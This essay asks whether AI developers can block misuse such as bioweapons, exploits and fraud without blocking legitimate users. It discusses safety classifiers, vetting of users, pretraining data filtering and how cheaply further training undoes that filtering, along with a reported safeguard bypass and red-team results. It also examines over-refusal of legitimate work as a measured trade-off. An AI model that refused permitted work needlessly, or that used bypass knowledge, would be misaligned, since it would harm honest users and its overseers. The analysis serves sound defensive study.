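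The option of blocking harmful uses matters less if it also blocks many legitimate ones. If a developer can stop most break-ins by turning away a few honest engineers, the hospital's lawyers can point to a reasonable alternative design. But if every refusal that stops a thief also stops an engineer, the developer is in much the same position as the hammer maker. People who argue about responsibility for AI often make opposite assumptions about which of these is true, without saying so.

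### The same email

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that harmful uses can't be blocked while legitimate ones remain. Suppose an email tells someone that a project deadline is close and asks them to open an attachment. This is ordinary office mail if a colleague sends it, but if a fraudster does, the attachment is malicious. The model writes the email without access to the attachment, so it could reliably refuse to write fraudulent emails only by refusing to write legitimate ones too.

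Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology, since most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work. They write that preventing all misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would put most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model has from a single request. They also think that developers, who profit from the good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but they see no legal tool for enforcing this.

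Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already made an exception for child sexual abuse images. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their main argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

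They are right about the email, but their argument is weaker when the user supplies the context, as when a thief asks for code to lock a hospital's records tonight. Two of their factual premises are also dated. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, and that information on making pathogens was readily available online anyway. Two years later, Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking skill. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the company judged that the new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Greater danger makes it easier to justify refusing some legitimate uses, even though it doesn't make them easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

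### Filters around a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that uses very little computation monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes. A more capable classifier then examines any exchange the detector flags, which was about 5.5 percent of traffic.

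In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38 percent for a version described in 2025. The older version also added 23 percent to the computing required, and the new system needs less than a twentieth as much computing as filters of that generation. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get around the new system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

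Refusing one request in 2,000 sounds like almost perfect separation, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1 request in 100 concerns biology and that every refusal falls on those requests. The filter then stops 5 percent of biology requests, and probably a much larger share of a virologist's. (Some of the refused requests may also have been harmful, so the figure isn't a pure error rate either.)

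In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these diversions by about 85 percent, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. The filter still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company explained that legitimate research can look like weapons work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

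So the company could separate patients and students from attackers within a couple of months, but not professional biologists.

In computer security, Anthropic aims to block requests for ransomware from everyone and to allow ordinary repairs and debugging. Harder cases fall in between, such as requests to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Criminals and hired security testers both write exploits. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". This is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point, even though Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to prefer a technical solution.

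A stricter filter usually blocks more legitimate users too. In June, the American government restricted Fable 5 because of a reported technique for getting around its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and that the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, to leave a safety margin.

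Anthropic changed what it blocked in the next version. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the public model could now look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Partly as a result, users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from its security filters. The hospital's engineer can use this model to find and repair the flaw, while a thief who finds the same flaw has to write the attack himself or get help elsewhere. This does separate the two uses, but it does little to stop a skilled thief, and a tester hired by the hospital can't get exploits from the model either.

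Outsiders disagree with Anthropic about how much Fable 5's filters hinder honest users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's statement that the filters triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief saw significantly more false alarms, often set off by terms central to routine defensive work. Both may be right, since Anthropic counted all users' sessions and the practitioner tested security prompts.

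### Checking the customer

A developer that doesn't know who is asking can try to find out, as OpenAI does in its programme for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI released the more permissive model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI says it prohibits even approved users from stealing data, making or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

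Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences. Vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser filters. At its release in September 2026, only a set of American organisations had access. Anthropic had said in August that biology and chemistry researchers would stay limited to its less capable models for now, though it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme.

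A human reviewer who vets users can check context that a model can't, for example by telephoning the hospital where a user says they work. The Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than one of the company's other models.

Vetting users favours people with institutions behind them. A freelance researcher who hunts for flaws may have no employer to vouch for her, and a small hospital in Kenya may need the model more than an American bank does but get it much later. It is also unknown how well vetting keeps criminals out. There appear to be no public figures on how many impostors get approved, how many honest applicants are turned away, or how often approved users break the rules.

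### What a developer can still choose before publishing weights

None of these controls works once a developer publishes a model's weights, so the developer can only act before then. It can test a worst-case version of the model first, as OpenAI did, or host its strongest model and publish a weaker one. It can also decide what the model learns.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested that last choice by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They listed terms associated with biological threats. For the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two of those terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Even a more selective version that used a classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing required.

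To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers used harmless questions on related subjects to measure how much knowledge the models had lost. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading. The filtered models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much further training as models withstood when developers had only tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

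A filtered model could still answer a question if given a document containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with such documents. Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered and rewrote harmful web text for a smaller model, which cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent but led to some extra refusals of harmless requests. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because dangerous science depends on precise facts found in few documents, while a model needs no particular knowledge to be abusive. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

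Rathi and Radford (2026) later made the cuts more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with only about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

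*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates what a model learns about a subject in a set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, this gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. A developer could use the method to make two models, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for the public.

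It is less certain that filtering lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The researchers also calculate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

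That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data. The harmless dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. This difficulty offers decent protection where the knowledge is scattered among specialists, but little for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made the attacker's task harder by suppressing medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out of the data. Their billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model whose data had only been filtered.

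All these methods separate knowledge by subject rather than by use, so a vaccine researcher who downloads a model without virology loses the same knowledge as a terrorist would. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. It proposes marking the dangerous sentences during training, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns to refuse dangerous questions. That might suit a hosted model, but with open weights an attacker can try to remove the refusals and keep the knowledge.

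Filtering training data would probably work even less well for software flaws, because a model trained without material on flaws couldn't repair them either. A hosted service, unlike a model released with open weights, could get around this by giving trusted users a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use documents they are shown.

### Four harms compared

Whether a developer can block misuse without much loss depends on how well it can recognise the misuse and how much honest users lose if it refuses everyone.

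| Harm | Honest people who want similar help | What would tell them apart | Cost of refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Vaccine and drug researchers | Training, employer and laboratory | High for a small profession, low for most people |
| Break-ins through software flaws | Programmers and hired testers | Permission from the system's owner | Very high for finding flaws, lower for writing exploits |
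| Fraud | Anyone who writes persuasive messages | The link, the attachment and the sender's honesty | Most of the product's value as a writing tool |
| Sexual images of real people | Adults who have consented | Proof of consent | Low |

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model can't determine whether the person consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They accept this trade-off as worthwhile, and many developers make it. A developer that refuses every request to undress someone in a photograph blocks legitimate uses along with harmful ones, but has little need to separate them.

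Fraud is the hardest of the four. Anthropic's security filters aren't designed to cover scams that involve no malware, though other filters may catch some. The useful evidence is often spread over many requests. One message about a deadline looks ordinary, but fraud is much easier to recognize across 5,000 messages to staff at different companies, each signed with the name of that company's own director. Monitoring accounts therefore works better against fraud than refusing individual requests, and email providers and banks will still have to catch much of the rest.

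Blocking help with biological weapons without also blocking legitimate work is moderately difficult, but a developer can reasonably refuse more legitimate requests in this area because one successful attack could kill so many people. Refusing legitimate requests at the same rate to prevent fraud would be hard to defend.

### Pistols and printers that block misuse

Legislators have started to require something similar for physical tools. Some popular pistols fire automatically once fitted with a small illegal part. California's Assembly Bill 1127, signed in October 2025, bars licensed dealers from selling pistols that can readily be converted this way, starting on 1 July 2026. Opponents object that the law removes common pistols from sale because criminals use a part that is already illegal.

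The toolmaker principle also applies to pistols that can be converted to automatic fire, but more weakly than it does to guns in general. Civilians have almost no lawful use for automatic fire, so a pistol that resists conversion still does nearly everything its lawful owner wants. Like a car's immobiliser, the design works without anyone having to judge the user's intentions. Buyers lose more if manufacturers withdraw a model and don't replace it.

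Harmful uses are harder to block on a 3D printer, which would have to recognise a gun part by its shape, because many harmless brackets and housings have similar shapes. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to have technology that blocks the printing of guns, and legislators in Washington state and California introduced bills with a similar aim. Colour photocopiers have long blocked the copying of banknotes, but many banknotes carry a pattern designed for machines to detect, which gun designs lack. Many owners can also replace the software on their printers, which puts the manufacturer in roughly the same position as an AI developer that has published its model's weights.

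The developer of a hosted chatbot has more information about how people use it than the maker of either product does, since users often explain what they want and the developer can review the account later.

### Measuring separation for one capability

The published figures mostly count requests, but hospitals care about completed attacks. If a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests, a thief who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes his account after five refusals, his chance falls to about 5 percent, unless he can easily open another, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did.

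A better test would recruit security professionals who have real repairs to make, and skilled testers who would attempt harmless imitations of real attacks. Some members of each group would use the model with its safeguards, some without them, and some would have only the best other tools available. The researchers would count how many projects people finished with each set of tools and how long they took. The researchers would also need to let the testers keep trying for weeks, as a determined criminal would.

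Refusing to help a thief achieves little if the thief can get the same help from another tool. That help need not come from a strong model. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and the system found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the system's hand-built parts, the model found none that caused a confirmed crash.

Researchers also have to check whether the harmful answers work. In the same study, an automatic grader marked 40 percent of attacks on one Anthropic model as successful, but a person who read those supposed successes found nothing usable in any of them. For an OpenAI model, the grader's figure was 60.9 percent and the reader's was 45.8 percent. Only one person read the answers, and both models are now old, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on automatic scores that no one has checked.

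Suppose, hypothetically, that safeguards cut the attacks completed by the testers from 40 in 100 to 4, while the repairs completed by the professionals fell only from 90 in 100 to 88. For that capability, the comparison with a hammer would be poor. If attacks fell only to 30 and repairs fell to 50, the comparison would be fairly good. Either result would need rechecking whenever a comparable model with weaker safeguards became available, because thieves could then use that model instead.
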